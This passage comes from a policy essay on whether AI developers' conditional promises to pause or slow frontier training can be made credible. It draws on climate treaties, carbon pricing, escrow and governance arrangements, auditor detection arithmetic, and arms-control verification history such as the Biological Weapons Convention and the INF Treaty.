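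An agreement that nearly everybody wants can also collapse if the parties set conditions of different strictness. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of ten countries, only one of which is determined not to cooperate. A second country will cooperate only if nobody refuses, a third tolerates one refusal, a fourth tolerates two, and so on. The first country's refusal makes the second refuse, those two refusals make the third refuse, and eventually all ten refuse. The same could happen with seven AI developers, starting with the least tolerant signer.

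### Thresholds that brought treaties into force

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to limit their emissions. It would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries that produced at least 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It was an assurance contract with two participation thresholds, and the second prevented a large number of small countries from bringing it into force on their own.

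The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions. In July 1997, its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that required developed countries to limit emissions but not developing ones. Cramton and colleagues interpret the vote as a demand for "a reciprocal deal we can trust". The economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, in a chapter of the same book, suspect that many senators just wanted to do nothing. President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol in 2001.

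That left Russia, with about 17%, in a very strong bargaining position. By 2004 enough countries had ratified, but their share of emissions was only about 44%. They could not reach 55% without Russia or the United States.

Russia had already won a more generous allowance for its forests in the negotiations over the Protocol's rules. In May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said he would speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the Protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after the Kyoto summit.

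Russia gave up very little by ratifying. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they were already about a third below that, so it had spare permits to sell. The threshold led Russia to join and let it demand something in return, but did not require it to reduce its emissions.

The wider results were similar. Éloi Laurent, another contributor to the book by Cramton and colleagues, notes that emissions from the countries on the Protocol's list, including the United States, fell by 10.6% between 1990 and 2012, about twice the promised amount. But emissions in Russia and the other former communist economies had already fallen by more than 38% by 1995, before countries negotiated the Protocol. Emissions in the richer countries on the list rose by 2%.

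Kyoto's threshold also applied only once, when the Protocol took effect, and no clause released the remaining countries when others left. Canada withdrew when it faced a large bill for permits, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, which began in 2013. By Gollier and Tirole's figures, the share of world emissions that the Protocol covered fell from more than 65% to less than 15% by 2012. The amendment that set the second period's targets needed 144 ratifications and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

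The 2015 Paris Agreement has a similar rule, requiring 55 countries and 55% of emissions, but it counts emissions worldwide. The United States and China, which together produced about 38% of those emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016. The EU's ratification a month later brought the total past 55%, and the agreement was in force by November, less than a year after the summit. No single country could block it, so none could make demands like Russia's.

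The Paris Agreement was easy to accept because each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while the agreement stayed in force. A pledge among AI developers would need a different rule, because if a developer with a quarter of the computing power left, the others would probably want their own restraint to end or at least shrink.

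### Conditional contributions under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a climate target and plan, called its nationally determined contribution. Many developing countries submit two targets, one that they will meet by themselves and a higher one that depends on help. In 2022, for example, Indonesia promised to be 31.89% below its projected emissions by 2030, or 43.2% below with international support.

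Most of these conditions concern money, technology or training. Indonesia, for example, is offering to cut more if somebody helps pay for it, not if Brazil cuts more, so its pledge is a purchase rather than mutual restraint. That makes sense for a country that has contributed little to climate change and has more urgent uses for its money.

These offers often don't say exactly how much money is needed or from whom, so nobody can tell when the condition has been met. Rich countries promised as a group to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 and got there two years late. Gollier and Tirole point out that a collective promise of this kind "commits no one", because no single country is responsible for the shortfall.

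Paying for restraint can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under a Kyoto Protocol scheme that let rich countries buy emission cuts in poor ones, companies had a reason to build dirty plants, or keep old ones running, so they could later earn credits for cleaning them up. A government that wants more help can exaggerate how much it would emit without that help. If a fund paid AI developers to cancel training runs, they might plan more of them.

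### One price for everybody

*Price carbon: I will if you will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015), a comment published in *Nature* two months before the Paris summit, proposed a different kind of conditional pledge. Countries would all agree to charge a common minimum price for each tonne of carbon dioxide, instead of promising separate cuts.

Suppose that each tonne of emissions does $50 of damage, spread evenly over ten identical countries. A selfish country deciding alone would charge its polluters $5 a tonne, because it ignores the $45 of damage to the others. Now suppose every country names a price, having agreed that all ten will charge the lowest price named.

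If your price is the lowest, raising it by a dollar makes all ten countries charge a dollar more, so you benefit from the other nine countries' cuts as well as your own. Each country does best by naming $50, even though they are all as selfish as before. This is the same matching pledge as in the example of the three companies that disagree about how long to pause, and it needs somebody to enforce the result.

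A country could meet the price with a tax, tradable permits or both. Dividing the country's revenue from carbon charges by its emissions would show whether it had met the price. The country would keep the revenue and could use it to lower other taxes.

Quantity targets don't offer a simple number for countries to agree on. Negotiators at Kyoto considered at least ten formulas for sharing out the cuts, then gave up and let each country write in its own figure. An equal percentage cut penalises an economy that has grown quickly since the base year. Equal permits per person would oblige rich countries to buy huge numbers of them from poor ones. Once the world total is fixed, one country can gain permits only if another loses them, so countries start competing for them.

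A quantity target is also riskier than a price target. Cramton and colleagues give the example of a country that expects to emit 100 million tonnes without any policy. It can promise either to emit no more than 90 million or to charge $20 a tonne, and it expects both promises to cost the same. If its economy grows faster than expected, so that it would have emitted 110 million tonnes without any policy, the quantity promise costs an extra $190 million, mostly for permits bought abroad, compared with an extra $10 million for the price promise. A country that fears the larger bill will make a weaker promise or leave the agreement, as Canada did.

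### Objections to the common price

A common carbon price raises a fairness problem, since a charge of $50 a tonne is much harder to bear in India than in Germany. The authors reply that a price, unlike a cap, would let India emit as much per person as the United States does. They also estimate that a $20 price would cost India only about $2 billion a year if it reduced emissions by 10%, because the revenue would stay in the country. They would add a fund that countries with above-average emissions per person pay into and other countries receive money from. At $1 for each tonne per person above or below the world average, using 2011 figures, the United States would pay about $12 per person and India would receive a little over $3.

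**Transfers.** Gollier and Tirole object that the fund brings back the complications that the single price removed, because every country will argue about its own payment. They also doubt that parliaments will send large sums abroad, and think handing out extra permits would attract less attention. Cramton and colleagues would settle one formula for all countries before negotiating the price. Countries near the average, which would pay or receive little, would decide how generous the formula should be. Cramton and colleagues doubt that permits would hide the money. Japan, for instance, had to publicly deny buying surplus permits from former Soviet countries.

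**Enforcement.** A government could collect the carbon charge and quietly return the money to its polluters, or not collect it at all. The authors answer that inspectors can check prices at petrol stations and on electricity bills every year, whereas countries usually set quantity targets 10 to 15 years ahead. They accept that the agreement would still need penalties. William Nordhaus, an economist who also contributed to the book, proposes a "climate club" whose members impose trade sanctions on countries that stay out.

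A harder problem is that countries prefer different prices. Under the lowest-price rule, one country that prefers $5 keeps the price at $5 for everyone. To avoid this, Cramton and colleagues suggest choosing the highest price that countries with, say, 70% of the population would accept, and binding only those countries. But the rest can then benefit without paying, which is the problem the common price was supposed to solve. Without trade sanctions or something similar, the proposal has no good way to deal with a large country that prefers to stay out.

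Governments have never tried a global carbon price, so the best evidence for the idea is still the laboratory experiment on common commitments described earlier. The paper proposing a global price also predicted that separate pledges with regular reviews would lead to less ambition over time, which was too pessimistic. In 2020 and 2021, the EU raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 40% to 55%, and Japan raised its own from 26% to 46% below 2013 levels. Cheaper solar and wind power probably helped, and raising a target is easier than meeting it.

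### How AI differs

Greenhouse gas emissions are fairly easy to measure, because a government can estimate most of its country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel the country extracts, imports and exports. The damage also builds slowly, so if a country breaks its promise for a year, the world gets only very slightly warmer and other countries have time to respond. Paris targets come up for renewal every five years, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

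Climate policy involves nearly 200 countries, and most can tell themselves that their own emissions hardly matter. Only a handful of companies, in two countries, build most frontier AI models, so each knows that its refusal could wreck an agreement. The small number should make a conditional pledge easier to negotiate, but it also puts every one of those companies in the position Russia held in 2004, when the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russian ratification.

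The larger difference from AI is that a country gains no lasting power over others by continuing to emit. If it keeps burning coal, it saves some money but gets the same climate as everyone else. Cutting emissions alone still slows warming a little and gives the country cleaner air. This is why the EU could promise its first 20% cut without waiting for anyone. Such a promise is much harder for an AI developer in a race.

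## What makes a developer's conditional promise believable?

The European Union offered to cut emissions by 30% if other countries met its conditions. They never did, so the offer cost it nothing extra. An AI company can similarly promise to slow down if its rivals do. If it expects them to refuse, it can offer a six-year pause as easily as a six-month one, and the longer offer makes it look more generous. Rivals therefore have good reason to ignore such a promise unless making it insincerely or breaking it would seriously hurt the company.

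### Paying now or paying later

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy believes it will fight. Promises work the same way. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, since few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue.

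The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a statement costly in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). It can sink costs by spending money now that it won't recover whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer if it breaks its word, for example through a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

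In the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, suppose B will slow down if it believes that A will. If A is honest, both slow down and A gets 3, instead of the 2 it would get if both raced. If A is dishonest, it races while B slows, and A gets 4 instead of 2. Being believed is therefore worth 1 to an honest A and 2 to a dishonest A, so if B demands an upfront sacrifice as proof, a dishonest A would be willing to make a bigger one.

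A penalty for cheating works better. If company A must pay 1.5 when it breaks its promise, it gets 2.5 by cheating and 3 by keeping its word. A company that keeps its word pays no penalty.

Upfront sacrifices are more informative when racing alone is unattractive. If a lone racer gets only 2.5, a dishonest company gains just 0.5 by being believed. Only an honest company would then be willing to sacrifice 0.7 to convince B.

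### What the wording lets outsiders check

A penalty is useless if nobody can tell when the company has broken its promise. In its June 2026 offer, Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would" slow down or pause if its leading rivals did the same and there were good enough ways to check.

Suppose that OpenAI and Google DeepMind stop training for three months and let inspectors in, while xAI and Anthropic keep training. Anthropic could say that the inspections weren't good enough, that xAI is also near the frontier, or that it has slowed down by a week. It could also say that its pledge was only a forecast of its own behaviour, which turned out to be wrong, and this would make it hard to show that Anthropic had broken a promise.

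A pledge could instead read: "Anthropic will not carry out any training run above 10²⁶ operations from 1 March to 31 August 2027, provided that OpenAI and Google DeepMind sign the same promise by 15 February and an auditor with access to all three companies finds no such run at either of them." (California's frontier AI law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.) On 15 February, anyone could see whether the rivals had signed. If they had, and the auditor found that they were complying, even one training run above the threshold at Anthropic in April would break the promise.

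Anthropic's 14-day rule falls between the two. It specifies an act and a duration, but Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier" and when their training has ended.

| | June offer | 14-day rule | Imagined pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose action it waits for | Unnamed developers at or near the frontier | Nobody's | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's |
| What Anthropic would do | Slow down or pause | Keep a new model out of research on future models | Carry out no large training run |
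| Dates | None | 14 days from the end of training | 1 March to 31 August 2027 |
| A clear breach | Hard to think of one | Using the model for that research on day 10 | A large run in April |
| Who might notice | Unclear | Staff and embedded evaluators | The auditor |

Precise wording has drawbacks too. Anthropic could keep the imagined pledge and still make progress by training several models just below the limit, or by improving its methods on small ones. A vague promise to "slow down" would rule out both in spirit, but nobody could use it to prove that the company had done anything wrong.

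Later statements can also make an offer less clear. In November, Amodei said that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with the June offer. He may have meant an open-ended halt rather than a temporary, verified one, but a rival considering the June offer would still want to ask which statement applied.

### Giving somebody else the power to object

A company can make its promise harder to drop by sharing the decision with people who would not profit from dropping it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, might serve this purpose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust elects and removes the directors who hold a majority of the authorised board seats. The Trust can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the CEO, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general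 shareholder matters.

The Trust's board majority may be weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary by the aggregator Head Topics, describes a board of seven. The Trust elects three directors, other shareholders elect three, and the Trust nominates the seventh, subject to the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

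The Trust could help stop directors from dropping a pledge for profit, but it would be less effective against founders who had changed their minds. It would also act slowly, because it would first have to replace directors, and a training run might be well under way by then. A stronger arrangement would put the pledge in the company's charter and require the Trust's consent to any change while rivals were meeting the pledge's conditions.

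A contract with an outside auditor could work faster. The auditor needs the right to publish its findings without the company's approval, and the company must not be able to fire it during the pause. Otherwise the company could stop the auditor from reporting a breach. If the companies shared an auditor, rivals also wouldn't have to trust one that Anthropic had chosen. TheWrap cites a report by The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had quietly discussed a standards body to coordinate testing of their models. Altman reportedly believed that the companies would have to create it without the US government's support.

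### Money in escrow

A company could also bind itself to its promise by depositing money with a bank. It would lose the deposit if the auditor found that its rivals had slowed down and the company had not, but would get the money back if the rivals never joined.

The deposit would have to be large. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Suppose cheating during a six-month pause would bring in an extra quarter of that, about $4 billion, and the auditor would have a 50% chance of catching it. The deposit would then have to exceed $8 billion. Anthropic could afford this, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand.

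But a developer may gain much more than a few months' revenue by breaking its promise. Before the listing, some estimates put Anthropic's value as high as $2 trillion. If secret training could raise that by 5%, the gain would be $100 billion and the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion, which is more than all its cash. Escrow might therefore be enough to secure a promise to delay a product, but probably not a promise to stay out of a race for superintelligence.

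If the money went to the rivals, they would profit from false accusations, so a charity that neither side controls would be a safer recipient.

Anthropic has meanwhile taken on spending commitments that make a pause harder. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power, which it would owe even during a pause. It could still pause training and use the chips to serve customers. But in his reading, Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that its core plan is for AI to improve itself, and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A rival deciding whether to believe the June offer, which is one hedged sentence, would have to weigh it against that plan.

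### The charge that pledges excuse racing

ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, thinks offers like Anthropic's do harm. Its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* describes a public relations method in which a company talks vaguely about both risks and benefits and lets worried people and enthusiasts each hear what they want. CNN asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the June article, whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause. He began by saying that Anthropic had built powerful technology and that "We're going to keep building it."

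ControlAI makes the same criticism of OpenAI. Within about a week of Anthropic's article, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development "when needed", while restating OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher.

This reading fits the June wording well, but it is harder to show that the statements reduced the pressure on the companies. TheWrap lists two bills that members of Congress introduced afterwards. A July bill would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down a dangerous model, and a September bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Members might have introduced more such bills if the companies had said nothing, but Anthropic's offer did not end lawmakers' worries.

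The Internet Governance Project argues that nobody could enforce the pause Anthropic describes. It says every government and computer firm would have to comply, and governments would not want to open their advanced technology to inspection. Even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, the others would have no way to stop it. The project once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew what such a body should do, but rival states wouldn't commit to it. It expects research on verification to run into the same problem.

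If this argument is right, Anthropic will never have to keep its promise. But the argument is strongest against a worldwide moratorium. The nuclear powers kept several moratoria that no one could enforce, and a pledge between three American companies would not need every computer firm in the world to take part. Anthropic made its offer easier to dismiss by describing a pause that needs developers in several countries.

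In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein also doubts that the race can slow down. He lists obstacles that he says Anthropic concedes: there is little time, developers can hide training runs, verification has to cover everyone, and chip makers have to cooperate. Anthropic's article is less clear about the last, because the sentence he quotes on computing power describes a future in which AI research is fully automated. He adds China as another obstacle, which Anthropic did not mention by name.

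Goldstein nonetheless thinks companies should attempt a collective effort, even if it is unlikely to succeed. His list explains why a sincere company might make its offer conditional, but also why an insincere one could make the same offer with little risk of having to act on it.

### Selling shares and selling safety

Some people suspected that Anthropic had timed its June article to suit its stock market listing. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports an older accusation by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that the company uses talk of safety to get regulations that slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this.

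The charge arose again in September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown two months before the listing. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, told TheWrap, "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for." TheWrap suggests that the essay also prepared investors for slower progress at Anthropic.

A selfish motive for making a pledge doesn't necessarily make the pledge false. A company that has sold its shares partly on its reputation for safety has more to lose if it breaks a safety promise, so the same motive can lead it to keep its word. This depends on investors noticing a broken promise and caring about it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and critics later accused it of abandoning the motto, but it has remained one of the most valuable companies in the world.

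### What even a cheap offer can do

A public offer creates common knowledge, which means everyone knows about the offer, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. Suppose three chief executives, A, B and C, would each slow down if the other two did, and each has privately heard this about the others. A may still hesitate because A can't be sure that B knows about C. That doubt goes away once all three have made the offer in public.

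A public offer also makes it easier for other companies to reply. The first company to suggest slowing down may look frightened or behind, while the next only has to agree. Altman agreed to accept outside evaluators within hours of Amodei's September essay, though Anthropic's commitment there was unconditional and required it to give up fairly little. OpenAI's June statement might be another example. ControlAI treats it as copied public relations, but it is also consistent with Anthropic having made the subject safer to raise. No rival is known to have answered the June offer with a date of its own.

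A good test would have been for OpenAI to publish a pledge like the imagined one above and ask Anthropic to sign it. Anthropic would then have had to accept, propose changes or explain its refusal. We learn little about a company from a vague offer that nobody takes up, though its rivals' silence is some evidence about them.

Finally, critics, employees and regulators can quote a conditional promise against the company that made it, as they are already doing with Anthropic's. But they can hold the company only to the words it used, and "we expect" commits it to little.

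### Do steps taken alone answer the charge?

ControlAI predicted in June that the companies' behavior would change little. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is evidence against this, at least for one company. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. In Fearon's terms, both delays are sunk costs, since Anthropic can't recover the lost time if its rivals ignore it.

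Anthropic's actions show that it will give up something for safety, or for its reputation for safety, but they are weaker evidence that it would keep a conditional promise. If a six-week delay persuaded rivals to stop for six months, a dishonest company would gain a large advantage by resuming in secret. The timing of the disclosures doesn't settle Anthropic's motive. Amodei gave the details 11 days after its shares began trading on 19 November, but the company had already disclosed a delay to investors in its October prospectus.

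Anthropic could have made its offer more believable by promising to extend its delay by another six weeks if OpenAI also delayed its next model by six weeks. That would have combined a first step with a clear condition, much as Osgood recommended for arms races. Instead, Anthropic tied any extension to its own safety progress, so a rival that waited would get nothing in return.

### A record of changed policies

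Rivals will also look at whether a company kept its earlier promises. Anthropic, for example, weakened its promise to pause when it revised its policy in February 2026. Suppose a rival thinks Anthropic is 80% likely to be reliable. It expects a reliable company to drop a promise that is hard to keep 10% of the time, and an unreliable one 70% of the time. After seeing one dropped promise, the rival should lower its estimate to about 36%.

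These numbers are invented, and the reason for the February change also matters. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued. That reason would not apply if the competitors stopped too. The change therefore counts against Anthropic's unilateral promises more than its conditional ones. According to Nolan, the new policy even commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

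Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because other people force it to. Goldstein describes one such case from June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A rival judging how much Anthropic would sacrifice willingly should leave such cases out.

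OpenAI has a similar problem because its position on regulation has shifted. ControlAI says that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but that by 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America against China. OpenAI pushed to override state AI laws in 2025, then endorsed state legislation in Illinois in 2026.

Companies need to change policies as they learn more. A pledge could allow changes with six months' notice, but forbid them while the others are keeping their side. Without such limits, a company could revise its pledge on the day its rivals accepted.

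### What shareholders change

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that it is a Delaware company. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. OpenAI has the same legal form. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on why this might matter. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, its directors could not have turned him down just because they distrusted him. The public benefit form is meant to avoid that situation.

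Anthropic's board is allowed to keep an expensive pledge, but the law doesn't require it to, because the directors decide how to balance public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that decision, so a rival or a worried member of the public can't. The board could use its discretion to conclude that racing serves humanity better than keeping the pledge. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if public benefit "becomes costly".

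Public shareholders can't easily force the board to change course either. The Los Angeles Times column says they will have no voice in how Anthropic is run, and the company warned them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose. They can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It would also reduce the wealth of employees who own stock, and those employees' votes help the founders control the company.

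OpenAI has avoided some of this pressure for now. In September, Altman said the company would delay its own listing because going public would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". Its existing investors still expect a return.

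## What happens when the parties cannot check each other?

A company that can cheat in secret has less reason to keep a promise. How much less depends on how likely its rivals are to notice, how much it gains before they do, and how often they mistake compliance for cheating.

### How much detection is enough?

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, companies A and B get 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. A company that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Suppose both have promised to slow down, and an auditor looks for cheating. The auditor catches a cheat with probability d, and raises a false alarm about honest companies with probability f. In either case, both companies go back to racing and get 2 each.

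If B keeps its promise, A can expect:

- by cheating, 4(1 − d) + 2d, which is 4 − 2d
- by keeping its promise, 3(1 − f) + 2f, which is 3 − f

A company does better by being honest than by cheating only if d, the chance that the auditor catches a cheat, is at least (1 + f) / 2, where f is the chance of a false alarm. With a 10% chance of a false alarm, the auditor has to catch at least 55% of cheats. False alarms raise the requirement because a company that may lose the benefits of the pause anyway has less to lose by cheating.

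The requirement depends much more on what a lone racer can win. The table shows the lowest detection rate that makes honesty pay.

| Payoff to a lone racer | No false alarms | 10% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.2 | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 10 | 88% | 89% | 91% |

The top row is the stag hunt described earlier, where nobody needs to check for cheating. A state that expects the first superintelligence to give it military dominance is in the bottom row.

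These figures apply when A is sure that B will keep its promise. If A thinks the chance is only 50%, the auditor has to catch 70% of cheats instead of 55%, because A also fears being the only one to slow down.

They also assume that B reacts every time the auditor catches A. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the process. If B acts on only half the breaches it hears about, even a perfect auditor deters A no more than one who catches 50% of cheats, and A will cheat.

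### Catching a cheat in time

The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches A before A has gained anything. Suppose instead that the auditor has a 20% chance of finding secret training each month. Over a six-month pause, the chance of finding it at least once is 74%, which is enough. But if three months of secret training would give A a lead that B can never close, only the first three months count, and the chance of finding it in time falls to 49%, which is too low.

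In a race with short leads, an auditor could be good enough for one pledge but useless for another. The auditor could search more aggressively, but that would probably raise more false alarms.

The risk of a false alarm also grows over time. At 2% a month, the chance of at least one is 11% over six months and 52% over three years. Two honest companies that agreed to a three-year pause, and to end it at the first alarm, would more likely than not end it early because of a false alarm.

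### Failing without a cheat

An accusation of cheating is weaker evidence than it seems when most parties are honest. If 100 of 1,000 companies cheat, an auditor who catches 55% of cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of honest companies will make 55 correct accusations and 90 false ones. A company that quits the pledge as soon as a partner is accused will usually be abandoning an honest partner. It would do better to investigate first, although this gives a real cheat a few more weeks to keep cheating.

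Rivals can also deliberately make false accusations. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of using germ weapons. Soviet Central Committee documents from 1953 describe the charges as fraudulent, according to slides by the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg hosted by the University of Maryland (2019).

Sometimes the parties never sign, because they expect cheating or false alarms. If A keeps its promise and B cheats, A gets 2 when the auditor catches B and 1 otherwise. With a 55% detection rate, A averages 1.55, less than the 2 it gets by refusing to sign. A should therefore sign only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will keep its promise. If slowing alone is worth −20 instead of 1, as in the earlier example of a state that fears a decisive defeat, A has to be about 92% confident that B will keep its promise.

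Even when the parties agree about what happened, they may disagree about whether it met the condition. If B stops training new models but keeps improving an old one, A can say that B never slowed down. An inspector can report what B did, but somebody still has to decide whether that counts as slowing down.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and now has 189 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. It has no inspection system. A British draft included verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it, according to the University of Maryland slides.

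A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. Under the convention, the complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" (quoted in United Nations, 2004). Such evidence is hard to get without inspections.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had five military institutes and 47 other facilities, many of them disguised as civilian laboratories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of the supposedly civilian part, put the programme's total staff at about 70,000. By 1987, the supposedly civilian part could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week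 if ordered to.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) names the high probability of keeping the programme secret as one of six factors behind the decision. Another was pressure from leading biologists, who weren't especially interested in weapons but knew the military would pay for genetic engineering.

Soviet officials also distrusted the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still making such weapons, which was false.

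The United States may have encouraged this belief by feeding the Soviet Union false hints in the late 1960s that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the two leading historians of the Soviet programme, calling this "a horrendous mistake". But Leitenberg's slides add that the available Politburo documents don't mention the hints, so they may have made no difference. If they did, the Soviet Union broke the ban partly because of false information from the United States.

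### What the West suspected, and how it found out

American intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme was poor in the 1970s. The clearest clue came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente.

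The Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. The University of Maryland slides state that the Soviet programme never produced such poisons. So Western governments publicised a breach that probably never happened, and they also failed to prove a real one.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main institutes, finally settled the matter when he defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. When Alibek delivered the official denial to the Soviet foreign ministry in 1990, a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

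The United States and Britain complained privately, partly because they didn't want to weaken Gorbachev, and did not build biological weapons in response. They could be patient because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and had given up biological weapons before the treaty existed. AI developers are unlikely to be as patient with a rival that has secretly trained a better model.

President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia promised to let American and British experts into its military sites. The three countries had agreed that visits would be reciprocal. Russian officials used this to demand access to American medical laboratories overseas, and they insisted on settling long lists of rules and definitions first. By 1996 the arrangement had failed, and the military institutes were still closed to foreign experts. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to claiming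 that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

In 2022 Russia made its own accusation, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The members held a formal meeting but could not agree on whether the allegations had merit, as Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts. A government falsely accused of violating the convention has no accepted way to prove its innocence.

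### The INF Treaty had inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were carried on trucks that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance.

The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The two sides settled on a narrower arrangement in which inspectors would watch a single missile factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of a permitted one. This would have missed some violations, but both governments thought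 it was good enough.

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and inspections continued until 2001. The treaty worked very well at getting rid of the existing weapons.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres, and that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too. No inspectors were left to settle either claim. The American government didn't want to publish all its evidence, since that could have shown Russia how the United States had collected it.

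The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. A year later it left the Open Skies Treaty, which had allowed observation flights, according to HCSS (2024), a research centre in The Hague. American AI companies are only a few months apart in capability, so a pledge between them could not survive such a slow response.

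### Why an honest party may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain why states so rarely limit their weapons, because a state that wants a deal can open its facilities and show that it is complying. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, they argue, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A perfect inspector would notice cheating immediately, and the two sides would return to the arms race they would have had anyway, having saved money in the meantime.

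An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

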